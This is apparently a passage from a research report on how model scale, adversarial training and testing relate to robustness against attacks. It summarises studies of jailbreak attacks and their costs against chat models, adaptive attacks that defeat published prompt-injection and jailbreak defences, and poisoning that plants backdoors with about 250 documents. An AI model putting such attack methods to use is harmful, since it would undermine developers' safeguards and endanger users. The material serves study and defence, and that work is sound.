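A classifier trained on one example learns a noisy weight for every coordinate, and an attacker can make the errors in those weights add up, as in the earlier example with 10,000 inputs. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise.

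Schmidt and colleagues saw a similar gap on real images. An adversarially trained network fitted the attacked CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, compared with about 87% of unattacked ones. The network was evidently large enough to fit its training set but generalized poorly to new attacked images.

This result depends on the bell-shaped noise. Schmidt and colleagues also studied data in which every coordinate is either −1 or 1. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer value undoes any small attack, so one example is enough again. MNIST resembles this case because most of its pixels are nearly black or white. More data isn't a complete remedy. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that it can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models in accuracy on new inputs.

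### When accuracy and robustness conflict

Sometimes even unlimited data doesn't help. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task of sorting examples into two classes, −1 and 1, using one strong clue and many weak ones. The strong clue gives the right class 95% of the time. Each weak clue is almost pure noise, but its average leans very slightly towards the right class.

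Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each with a lean of 0.03 and noise of typical size 1. Their average is right about 99.9% of the time, so an accurate classifier will rely on it. But an attacker who moves every weak clue by 0.06 reverses the lean, and the average is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. The strong clue stays as reliable as before, because a change of 0.06 can't turn 1 into −1.

No classifier can avoid this conflict. After the attack, a typical input from class 1 has a strong clue pointing to 1 and weak clues pointing to −1. An unattacked input from class −1 looks the same when its strong clue is wrong. A classifier that gets these exceptions right must therefore get the attacked inputs wrong. There are 19 typical inputs for every exception, so a classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. At 99% ordinary accuracy, robust accuracy is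 at most 19%, and at 96% it is at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong clue has 95% ordinary accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

The conflict arises because Tsipras and colleagues chose a task for which no classifier is both robust and very accurate. A critic can object that image recognition may not be such a task, because people recognise objects accurately despite tiny changes to pixels. Tsipras and colleagues reply that models beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile patterns that people ignore. Even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, some of current models' accuracy may come from such patterns.

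### When larger models rely more on shortcuts

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found cases in which enlarging a model increased its error on the group of examples it classified least accurately. In one experiment, networks classified photographs of celebrities by whether the person had blond hair. Few of the men did, so a network could use gender as a shortcut. The researchers divided the photographs into four groups by hair colour and gender, then trained networks of widths from 1 to 96, giving the groups equal total weight. For each network, they recorded the error on the group with the highest error.

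The average error fell as the networks grew, but the worst-group error rose from 25.6% for the smallest network to more than 60% for networks large enough to fit every training example. The large networks had their highest error rate on blond men. In a second experiment, models had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with the background as the shortcut. A fairly small model had the lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, while models that fitted all the training data had at least 42.4%.

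A small model can't memorise the exceptions, so if it uses the shortcut, it makes many errors on heavily weighted groups. It does better by learning what blond hair looks like. A large model can use the shortcut for most photographs and memorise the few blond men in the training set, which doesn't help it classify blond men in new photographs.

In simulations, larger models did worse on the worst group only when the majority groups were big enough and the shortcut was informative enough compared with the real pattern. When the groups were the same size, larger models did best. The harm from size may also depend on training until no errors remain, since stronger regularisation, which discourages extreme parameters, lowered the worst-group error in large models. Discarding most of the majority examples also helped. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small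 one trained on all of it, both on average and on the worst group. Larger models can therefore do worse on the worst group, but this depends on the data and the training method as well as the size.

### Errors close to almost every input

In some high-dimensional spaces, even a very low error rate leaves errors near most inputs. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied points on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. A classifier has to say which sphere a point is on. If it is wrong on a share μ of the inner sphere in d dimensions, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

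Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √d

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of at most 0.10, while two random points on the inner sphere are typically 1.4 apart. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only doubles the distance, to 0.21. The bound holds for a model of any size, so greater size helps only if it lowers the error rate, and then only slowly.

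One network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but a deliberate search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. Three designs, including a wider and much deeper network, came close to the theoretical limit.

The bound assumes that some errors remain. With unlimited training data, a network suited to spheres learned a perfect solution, which has no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that is nearly perfect on this task with a modest amount of data. Real photographs also may not behave like points on a sphere.

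Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Take any class that the classifier assigns to at most half of all possible images. The share of that class's images that are either misclassified or within distance ε of an image with a different answer is at least

1 − U · e^(−2πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density of the class, relative to spreading its images evenly over all possible ones. If U is 1 and ε is 1, the share is 99.97%. For images of 784 pixels, that is a small change, since two random images are about 11 apart.

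The weak point is the assumption that the images are spread out. If U is 10,000, the formula gives a negative number for the same ε and so guarantees nothing. Real images are highly concentrated because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so U may be very large.

Shafahi and colleagues also showed that having many pixels isn't enough to make a task vulnerable. If every pixel of a digit becomes a block of identical pixels, the smallest change that can fool every classifier grows in proportion to the size of the image. Ordinary classifiers were easier to fool on the enlarged digits, but that was a weakness of their training. CIFAR-10 images contain about as many pixel values as digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, yet CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool, even after adversarial training. Image complexity seems to matter more than the number of pixels.

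### What theory leaves to measurement

*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there is still little theoretical understanding of how neural networks withstand attacks. For deployed models, experiments have to answer at least these questions:

- How fast does the worst-case error on new inputs fall as parameters, data and computation increase, when researchers vary each one separately?
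- Does training find the smooth solutions that a large network can represent, and does it have to include attacked inputs to do so?
- How many dimensions do real data effectively have, and how noisy are the labels? The answers could change the size that the universal law requires by orders of magnitude.
- How much of a model's accuracy comes from fragile patterns that a robust model would have to give up?
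- In a given training set, are the shortcuts informative enough, and the exceptions rare enough, for a larger model to do worse on the exceptions?

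## What experiments show about scale and resistance to attack

Premise 5 is that more scale does not by itself remove the failures of effective models. In some experiments, researchers test this directly by enlarging a model without training it to resist attacks. In others, they also train the model to resist attacks, and size helps more consistently. Most of the researchers report an attack success rate, which is the percentage of correct answers that become wrong under attack. This rate excludes inputs the model already got wrong, so a large model does not look robust merely because it is more accurate.

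### Larger models without defensive training

The result most favourable to size comes from images. Zimmerli, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image classifiers with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters. The average attack success rate fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters:

attack success rate (%) = 141.2 − 13.4 × log₁₀(number of parameters)

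By this formula, a model with 100 million parameters fails on 34% of the altered images and a model with a billion fails on 21%. Models with more parameters also tended to be trained on more images, but when Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, they found that ten times the parameters lowered the failure rate by 12.5 points and ten times the images lowered it by only 0.5.

However, the alterations were colour changes, geometric masks, added objects, standard corruptions and artistic renditions. Nobody searched for the alteration that would fool a particular model. The figures are therefore closer to average than worst-case error under distribution shift, and are weak evidence about an attacker who keeps trying until something works. Zimmerli and colleagues leave the question of whether the trend holds for optimized attacks to future work.

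The 36 models also differed in design and training, so some of the robustness attributed to size may come from other improvements. The most robust, a DINOv2 model with 1.1 billion parameters, failed on 10.3% of the altered images. It was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, while models that did almost as well were trained on about 155 times as many. A much smaller model, a ResNet-50 with 26 million parameters, came close to human accuracy on masked images after training on similar ones, but its resistance didn't extend to masks in new colours.

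For text there is a more controlled study, which did use optimized attacks. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, took ten models from the Pythia family, which share a design and a training set, and several from the newer and more capable Qwen2.5 family. The smallest had 7.6 million parameters and the largest 14 billion. In six of the seven tasks, the model chose between two answers:

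- whether an email is spam
- whether a film review is positive
- which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful
- which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless
- whether two passwords match
- which of two words is longer

The seventh task tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refuse harmful requests. The researchers used GCG, a strong attack that needs access to the model's parameters, and two attacks that don't need this access, BEAST and a weak baseline called RandomToken.

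Even tiny models can do most of these simple tasks, which allows a fair comparison across sizes. Without an attack, the smallest Pythia model classified 98% of emails correctly and the largest 99%. Under attack, the effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference on word length. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models seemed somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

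The refusal task was the exception, with each larger chat model resisting attacks better than the next smaller one. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chat models had already gone through safety training. If so, the result is evidence about scale combined with defensive training.

Experiments on reward models had similar results. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training, so if it overrates bad answers, the chatbot learns to produce them. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked three versions of a very accurate reward model, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. As far as they know, none had received adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and one attack, sentence injection, succeeded more often on larger models. Three sizes are too few to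 establish a trend, but they show that a larger, more accurate model isn't always more robust.

Earlier studies also had mixed results. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) lists one in which chat models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, while models without that training did not. Another found no link between size and resistance within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models can even be easier to attack. One attack exploits a model's ability to learn from examples in a long prompt, and it needs fewer examples to work on larger models, which learn faster.

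Increasing a model's size alone sometimes makes it much more resistant to attack, sometimes has no effect and occasionally makes it less resistant. A developer could not rely on size without testing the particular task and attack.

### Adversarial training on images

The best evidence on scale combined with adversarial training comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' best network classified 46% of them correctly under attack. By 2024 the record had risen to 71%, against attacks that changed no pixel by more than 8 of 255 steps. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examines whether more scale would close the remaining gap.

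They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters. Each network learned from 5 to 100 million artificial pictures made by image generators of varying quality. They then fitted a scaling law to the results. For perfect artificial pictures, its simplest form is

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where L is a loss that combines errors on ordinary and attacked images, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow, but E remains even if both are infinite. Worse pictures raise both B and E, so adding more of them helps less.

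According to the fitted law, a developer with good artificial pictures should increase parameters and data at about the same rate. Researchers had been making their networks too large for their data. A network with 79 million parameters that saw more pictures was about one percentage point more accurate under attack than an earlier record holder with 267 million parameters, using the same amount of training computation. So in adversarial training, too, adding parameters can be the wrong way to use a fixed amount of computation.

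The team used these findings to train a larger network, which correctly classified 73.7% of images under attack, a record, and 93.7% of unattacked images. They predicted from the law that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect artificial images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, more than a hundred million times what their record network needed. Those operations would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available.

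An extrapolation that long could easily be off by a few orders of magnitude. It also assumes the same kind of network and training method, and Bartoldson and colleagues present it as a reason to look for better ones. Still, it quantifies premise 5 for one well-studied problem, where scale helped but the remaining gap was far too wide to close by scale alone.

### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

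Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the predicted ceiling is 90% rather than 100% because some attacks change a picture so much that its label is no longer correct. If an attack makes a picture of a horse look like a frog, a network that answers "frog" has not really made a mistake.

To check the predicted ceiling, the researchers showed three people and GPT-4 the 2,629 test images that had fooled their best network under attack. The people classified about 64% of them correctly. Assuming they would also be right on all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, very close to the prediction.

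Human error is a crude measure of how many images are invalid, because people also misread valid images and sometimes guess correctly on invalid ones. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, about 7% of the full test set. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice, often because the attack had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class.

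Removing the invalid images raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5% and estimated human accuracy from 90.5% to 96.5%. The gap stays at about 17 points, so invalid images don't explain why networks do worse than people, though they do explain why nobody can score 100% on this test.

The estimate comes from a small sample of raters, all members of the research team. It also slightly overstates human performance, since the attacks targeted the network and nobody searched for changes that would fool a human. The result may not apply to larger photographs, where a change of 8 steps per pixel may damage a picture's meaning more or less than it does in smaller ones.

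### Adversarial training on language models

Howe and colleagues also adversarially trained their text classifiers. In each round they attacked 200 training examples, added them to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarial training of image classifiers has tended to lower it.

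Larger models needed fewer training rounds to reach a given level of robustness, so they learned more from each attacked example. But each round takes more computation in a larger model, and the total computation was higher. Large and small models improved at similar rates, so a large model that started out more robust kept its lead during training but didn't extend it.

Developers don't know which attacks to expect, so it matters whether this robustness carries over to attacks the model hasn't seen. Models of all sizes trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack. Training against a weak attack protected much less against a strong one. After small models were trained against RandomToken, GCG still succeeded up to 75% of the time, compared with more than 95% before, and larger models improved even less.

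Model size helped most when the attack changed moderately. Howe and colleagues trained models against attacks that altered one part of the input, then moved the alteration slightly. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the researchers moved the alteration to the opposite end of the input, no model resisted reliably.

Tamber and colleagues show how much training can improve resistance to attack without changing a model's size. They trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters against several attacks at once. Two attacks that had succeeded more than 93% of the time then succeeded less than 65% of the time, and the success rate of sentence injection fell from 2.3% to 0.03%. Average accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell by only 0.4 points. But a fourth attack, which was not used in training, still succeeded 97% of the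 time, although it needed about 70% more steps.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more from computation

An attacker can use more computation too. Howe and colleagues found that the success rate rises smoothly as an attacker spends more. If p is the success rate and C the attacker's computation, the pattern is roughly

p / (1 − p) = k × C^a

where k and a depend on the model and the attack. If a is 1, for example, ten times the computation raises a success rate of 1% to about 9%, and one of 50% to about 91%. The curve has no threshold below which an attack is harmless, so a model that resists 99% of attacks today may resist far fewer when computation is cheaper. Larger models usually had a smaller a, which means that extra computation bought the attacker less, but this was not true of every task.

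To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues asked how much an attacker must spend on one input to succeed 2% of the time, given what the defender has spent on adversarial training. For a model of a given size, the answer is roughly

A = c × D^s

where A is the attacker's computation, D the defender's, and c and s are constants. If s were 1, the attacker would have to double A whenever the defender doubled D. In every model they studied, s was less than 1. Suppose it is 0.5. When both sides double their spending, the attacker has twice as much as before but needs only 1.41 times as much, so attacks succeed more often. Against attacks that differed from those used in training, defenders did even worse.

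The comparison is between how fast each side's compute grows, not how much each side uses in total. A developer runs adversarial training once to protect every copy of the model, while an attacker has to spend compute on each input. Even so, a developer who only trains the same model for longer will fall behind an attacker whose compute grows as fast.

Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender. With the same compute used for defence, an attacker needed more compute against a larger model. Attackers kept the advantage at every size tested, but Howe and colleagues raise the possibility that, if the trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it.

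Canale reached a more optimistic result using the same data. He registered his method publicly before looking at any outcomes. He took Pythia spam classifiers of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and calculated how much computation it took to bring GCG's success rate down to 10% while keeping ordinary accuracy within two points. With N for the number of parameters,

defence computation needed ∝ N^0.60

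with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much defensive computation. All Pythia models read the same amount of text, so the cost of their original training grows in proportion to N. As a share of that cost, defence fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. On three other tasks the exponent was between 0.35 and 0.49, although on one of them, word length, the uncertainty was too large for a verdict.

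These findings are compatible because the experiments varied different things. Canale held the attack at 128 steps and made the model larger, while Howe and colleagues kept the model's size constant and let both the attacker and the defender use more compute. In the formula, Canale's result depends mainly on how c changes with model size, while the result from Howe and colleagues concerns s.

If s is 0.5 again, a developer who moves to a model ten times as large can match the old level of protection against a 128-step attack with about four times the computation, a small increase compared with the computation the larger model itself requires. But if attackers then use ten times as much computation against that model, the developer needs a hundred times as much adversarial training to hold them to the same success rate. So a developer may be able to keep protecting larger and larger models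 against a known attack of fixed strength, while attackers with growing resources still succeed more often.

The exponent of 0.60 could also be too low. To keep compute similar across sizes, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest models for up to 60 rounds and the largest for as few as 5, and they strengthened the attacks more slowly for the small models. Canale thinks this probably inflated the compute needed to defend the small ones. Among the four smallest sizes, which shared a training schedule, the exponent was 0.25, but the interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to support a conclusion. The result also depends on the method of defence. When the models trained against RandomToken instead, none reached the 10% target at any amount of compute Howe and colleagues measured.

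### What it costs to attack a larger model

Attackers can also choose between methods, and they have no reason to use one that takes more computation if one that takes less works. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured the computation used by three attacks on Qwen2.5 chat models, in trillions of arithmetic operations. The table shows the average computation per request by the time half of 200 harmful requests had succeeded, and the share that succeeded within ten steps.

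| Attack | Measure | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Computation | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 |
| GCG | Success | 99% | 81% | 73% |
| PAIR | Computation | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| PAIR | Success | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| JailBroken | Computation | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 |
| JailBroken | Success | 99% | 98% | 94% |

From the 0.5-billion-parameter model to the 7-billion-parameter one, the computation GCG used rose 20-fold and its success rate fell by about a quarter. Much of the rise in computation came from running a larger model, because each step of GCG takes computation roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and the larger model has 14 times as many. Only the rest of the rise reflects greater resistance. Even against the larger model, the attack was quick. A run over all 200 requests took between 3 and 10 hours on a single graphics processor, or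 one to three minutes per request.

An attacker would prefer JailBroken in any case, because its cost rose only 2.8 times and it still succeeded with 94% of requests against the largest of these models. A developer who moved from the smallest model to the largest would pay about 14 times as much to run it, but would make the cheapest attack less than three times as expensive.

An attacker may also avoid the heavy computation of working on a large model by preparing the attack on another model. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that GCG attacks prepared this way succeeded on 15% of the requests against Qwen3-8B. The rate is low, but the attacker needed no access to the target's parameters.

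Training mattered more than size against the JailBroken attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared four versions of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, from successive stages of its training. JailBroken succeeded with every request against the version that had only learned to predict text. Training on example conversations lowered the success rate to 50%, but two later stages, meant to make the answers better and more accurate, raised it to 67% and then 90%.

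Safety training does not help against every attack either. PAIR succeeded against a version of Qwen3-4B with special safety training 75% of the time, compared with 98% for the standard version. But GCG succeeded more often against the safety-trained version, 67% of the time compared with 36%. A language model judged whether each attack had worked, so small differences may not be real, though the 31-point increase for GCG probably is.

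### Longer reasoning before an answer

Developers can also use extra computation to let a model reason for longer before it answers. In 2025 Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. They did no adversarial training for the tasks and did not adapt the reasoning to the attack. Most attacks succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. Howe and colleagues cite the work as a sign that this kind of scaling can reliably improve robustness.

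This is some of the best evidence against a strong reading of premise 5, because the improvement came from computation alone. It doesn't show the effect of adding parameters, since each model's parameter count stayed the same. Longer reasoning helped most when the task had a clear right answer, such as a sum or an explicit instruction to follow. It helped less when the rules were unclear about whether a request was acceptable, because a model can reason at length and still be persuaded to adopt the wrong reading of an unclear rule. The researchers also found attacks aimed at the reasoning itself. The results of *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that longer reasoning also does little for a model that has misread a picture.

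### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also poison a model's training data by planting documents in it. One aim of poisoning is to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Larger models might seem safer because they train on more text, so a few bad documents make up a smaller share of it.

In 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch to test whether larger models take more poisoned documents to compromise. About 250 were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, the number needed would have grown by the same factor. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up less than a thousandth of one per cent of the training text.

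Adding clean data therefore did not make the poisoned documents less effective. The main experiments used a simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish, and more complex behaviour might need more poisoned documents. Nobody has shown that the number needed stays constant for models a hundred times larger. But the experiments increased model size and training data together, as developers do in practice, and these increases gave almost no protection.

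Other work suggests that larger models can be more vulnerable. Canale's survey includes a study of models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters in which the larger ones were more susceptible to poisoned data, and another in which backdoors survived safety training best in the largest models.

Canale also planted a backdoor in five Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and tried to train it away. Success depended far more on whether the defender knew the trigger than on the size of the model. Training on 128 to 256 examples that included the trigger was enough to remove the backdoor. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't include it, and when the examples lacked it, the backdoor survived at four of the five sizes.

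### How far small models can stand in for frontier ones

Almost all of these experiments used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Researchers need to train and attack dozens of copies, which they can afford only with small models, and the strongest attacks need access to parameters that the leading companies keep secret. The largest model that Howe and colleagues adversarially trained had 11.6 billion parameters. The largest model in Meta's open Llama 3.1 family has 405 billion, about 35 times as many.

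A trend measured on small models can mislead even if it is accurate. Suppose the cost of defending a model has two parts, with n for its size relative to the smallest model tested:

cost = 100 × n^0.5 + n

For the smallest model, the first part is 100 and the second is 1. A researcher who measured the cost at n = 1 and n = 100 would find an exponent of about 0.52 and predict a cost of roughly 130,000 for a model a million times as large as the smallest. The true cost would be 1.1 million, because the second part, which contributes little in the small models, would by then dominate. Canale proves that when a cost is a sum of such terms with different exponents, fits on small models always underestimate the cost for large ones. In his data the exponent seemed to rise with size, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.06). Other kinds of cost could level off, and small models would then make the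 problem look worse than it is.

Results also differ between models of the same size from different families. Size made less difference in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia, perhaps because the Qwen2.5 models had trained on far more text, much of it written by larger models. Frontier models differ from both in their safety training, and many reason before answering, so one can't infer their robustness directly from a curve for Pythia. Canale makes no claim about how the resources needed for defence grow for current frontier models.

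Experiments on small models can show that greater size doesn't guarantee greater robustness, since a single model family in which it fails to help is a counterexample. They are also useful for comparing defences, because researchers can repeat the same experiment at many sizes and see whether the ranking changes. But they are poor evidence for a particular attack success rate or scaling exponent in frontier models. Developers who need those numbers have to measure them on models close in size and training to the one they plan to release.

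## What testing can and cannot show

Trust in an opaque model rests on testing (premise 3), but tests cover few of the possible inputs (premise 4). Even a developer who tests the exact model they plan to release can try only a tiny share of the inputs it will receive. We can calculate exactly how much a sample of tests can show, but the calculation depends on assumptions that often fail for language models.

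### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share p of its uses, and a tester tries n uses picked independently and at random. The chance that the model gets through all n without a failure is

(1 − p)^n

If there are no failures, the tester will want to know how large p could still be. The usual convention, 95% confidence, is to rule out any p that would have given a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

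p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 10,000 tests can be 95% confident that the model fails in fewer than 3 of every 10,000 uses. If people use it a billion times a day, it could still fail up to 300,000 times a day.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | up to 10 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | up to 300,000 |
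| 1 million | 3 in a million | up to 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | up to 1 |

These are upper limits, not estimates, so a model that passes all 10,000 tests may never fail. A single failure among the 10,000 would raise the limit from 3 to about 4.7 in 10,000. A billion uses a day is realistic. Test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed language models process billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

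### Software that nobody can test for long enough

Engineers who wrote aircraft software faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in ten billion hours. A tester would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure when running one copy, or 114 years when running 10,000 copies at once.

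Requiring a failure rate of one per billion hours is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one failure in 30 years.

Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the frequent ones appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated one program's failure rate and found that it would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so Littlewood and Strigini argue that confidence in a repaired program requires another long run without failures. New faults are a greater worry for neural networks, because retraining a model to remove one failure can change its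 behaviour elsewhere.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone with no other information should expect after a program has run without failure for a time t₀. The probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is an even chance that the next 1,000 hours will also be free of failures, but only a 1 in 11 chance that the next 10,000 will be. Much more confidence than that has to come from a source other than the test.

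Confidence in a bridge's safety can come from a simple design, a safety margin or a close resemblance to bridges that have stood for years. Littlewood and Strigini thought these helped less with software, which tends to fail on unusual combinations of events rather than under a measurable stress. They help even less with a network whose internal logic nobody understands.

A developer can still appeal to its track record. If a method has produced a good product all n times it was used, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that the next product will be good is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 90% after eight successes. This assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, but developers build each new model to do things its predecessors couldn't. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with earlier models as one of four arguments that the company's current models don't have severe,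 undetected misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that the company didn't intend. It claims only that this experience makes such misalignment "unlikely", which is about as much as a short track record can support.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while acknowledging how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability that way.

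One way models are easier to test than aircraft is that tests can run much faster than real use. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program received only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testing it to their standard would take about 16 days. A model that makes a few hundred decisions a year could be tested on many lifetimes' worth of cases before anyone relied on it. But for a chatbot with a billion uses a day, even a huge test is small compared with a week of use. Somebody also has to check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

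### Tests that differ from use

The rule of three assumes that the tester draws cases at random from the conditions of use. Suppose the tests leave out 1% of real uses, such as questions in a language that the testers don't speak. The model could fail on all of those uses and still pass 10,000 tests. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 1.03% instead of 0.03%, which allows more than 10 million failures a day at a billion uses a day. A million more tests of the same kind would hardly lower that limit.

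Littlewood and Strigini say that a program's reliability is always relative to a particular environment. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to convert a figure measured in one environment into a figure for another.

The tests must also be independent. If a model fails on the same questions nearly every time, as models did in *Humanity's First Exam*, asking one question a hundred times is closer to one test than to a hundred.

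Developers can reduce the mismatch by taking tests from recent real use or from a small trial release, as Jones and colleagues suggest. Such tests still leave out whatever people start doing later, and they have reason to try new things with a more capable model.

### Inputs that somebody chose

Attackers don't choose inputs at random, so the rule of three can't put an upper limit on how often they succeed. Tests with random noise poorly predicted how networks would handle deliberately chosen changes to images, and tests with a fixed set of old attacks can miss weaknesses to new ones. To find out how well a defence works, researchers need adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat that particular defence, like those that beat the defended Go programs.

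A defence can withstand the usual attacks without removing the errors those attacks exploit. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences for image models that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven of them only made the model's errors harder for the usual attacks to find. Using attacks adapted to each defence, the researchers completely defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other.

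Defences for language models have fared no better. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 of them. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to help with something harmful, and others to stop prompt injections, in which third-party text makes a model act against its user. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

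The first set of results evidently reflected weak attacks more than strong defences. Nasr and colleagues used considerable resources, so their figures don't show how often a casual attacker would succeed. But calling a defence robust means claiming that it withstands determined attackers too.

Recent commercial models resist attacks better, though their scores also depend on how long the attacker keeps trying. Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios (*Adaptive Adversaries*, 2026). Between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt, but between 8.3% and 19.0% succeeded when the attacker could see the earlier replies and try up to 15 times. Some of the rise may come from repetition alone, since 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time. A test that stopped after one attempt would have made the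 models look safer than they were.

An overall score can also hide a serious weakness. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. An attacker who knew this would use that scenario against Opus.

### What counts as a failure

Testers have to agree on what a failure is before they can count failures. This is fairly easy for an image classifier, because the permitted changes to the image are fixed and any wrong label counts. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that language models have made every part of this harder.

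Testing a model for safety is hard partly because people disagree about what text is harmful. A set of instructions may be dangerous, useless or freely available in a library, and people without the relevant expertise often can't tell which. There is also no agreed limit on what an attacker may do, because any text could be an attack. A model can avoid every harmful answer by refusing every request, so testers also have to measure how useful it is.

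Testers usually have another language model judge the answers, which introduces its own errors. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. Others can be fooled by the same attack that worked on the model under test. A defence that used the same judge to filter out harmful answers would get a perfect score no matter how many the judge missed.

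These errors also affect the rule of three. If a judge notices only half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after n tests with no detected failures is 6/n instead of 3/n. Rando and colleagues add that companies often update their models without announcing it, so a published result may describe a version that is no longer available.

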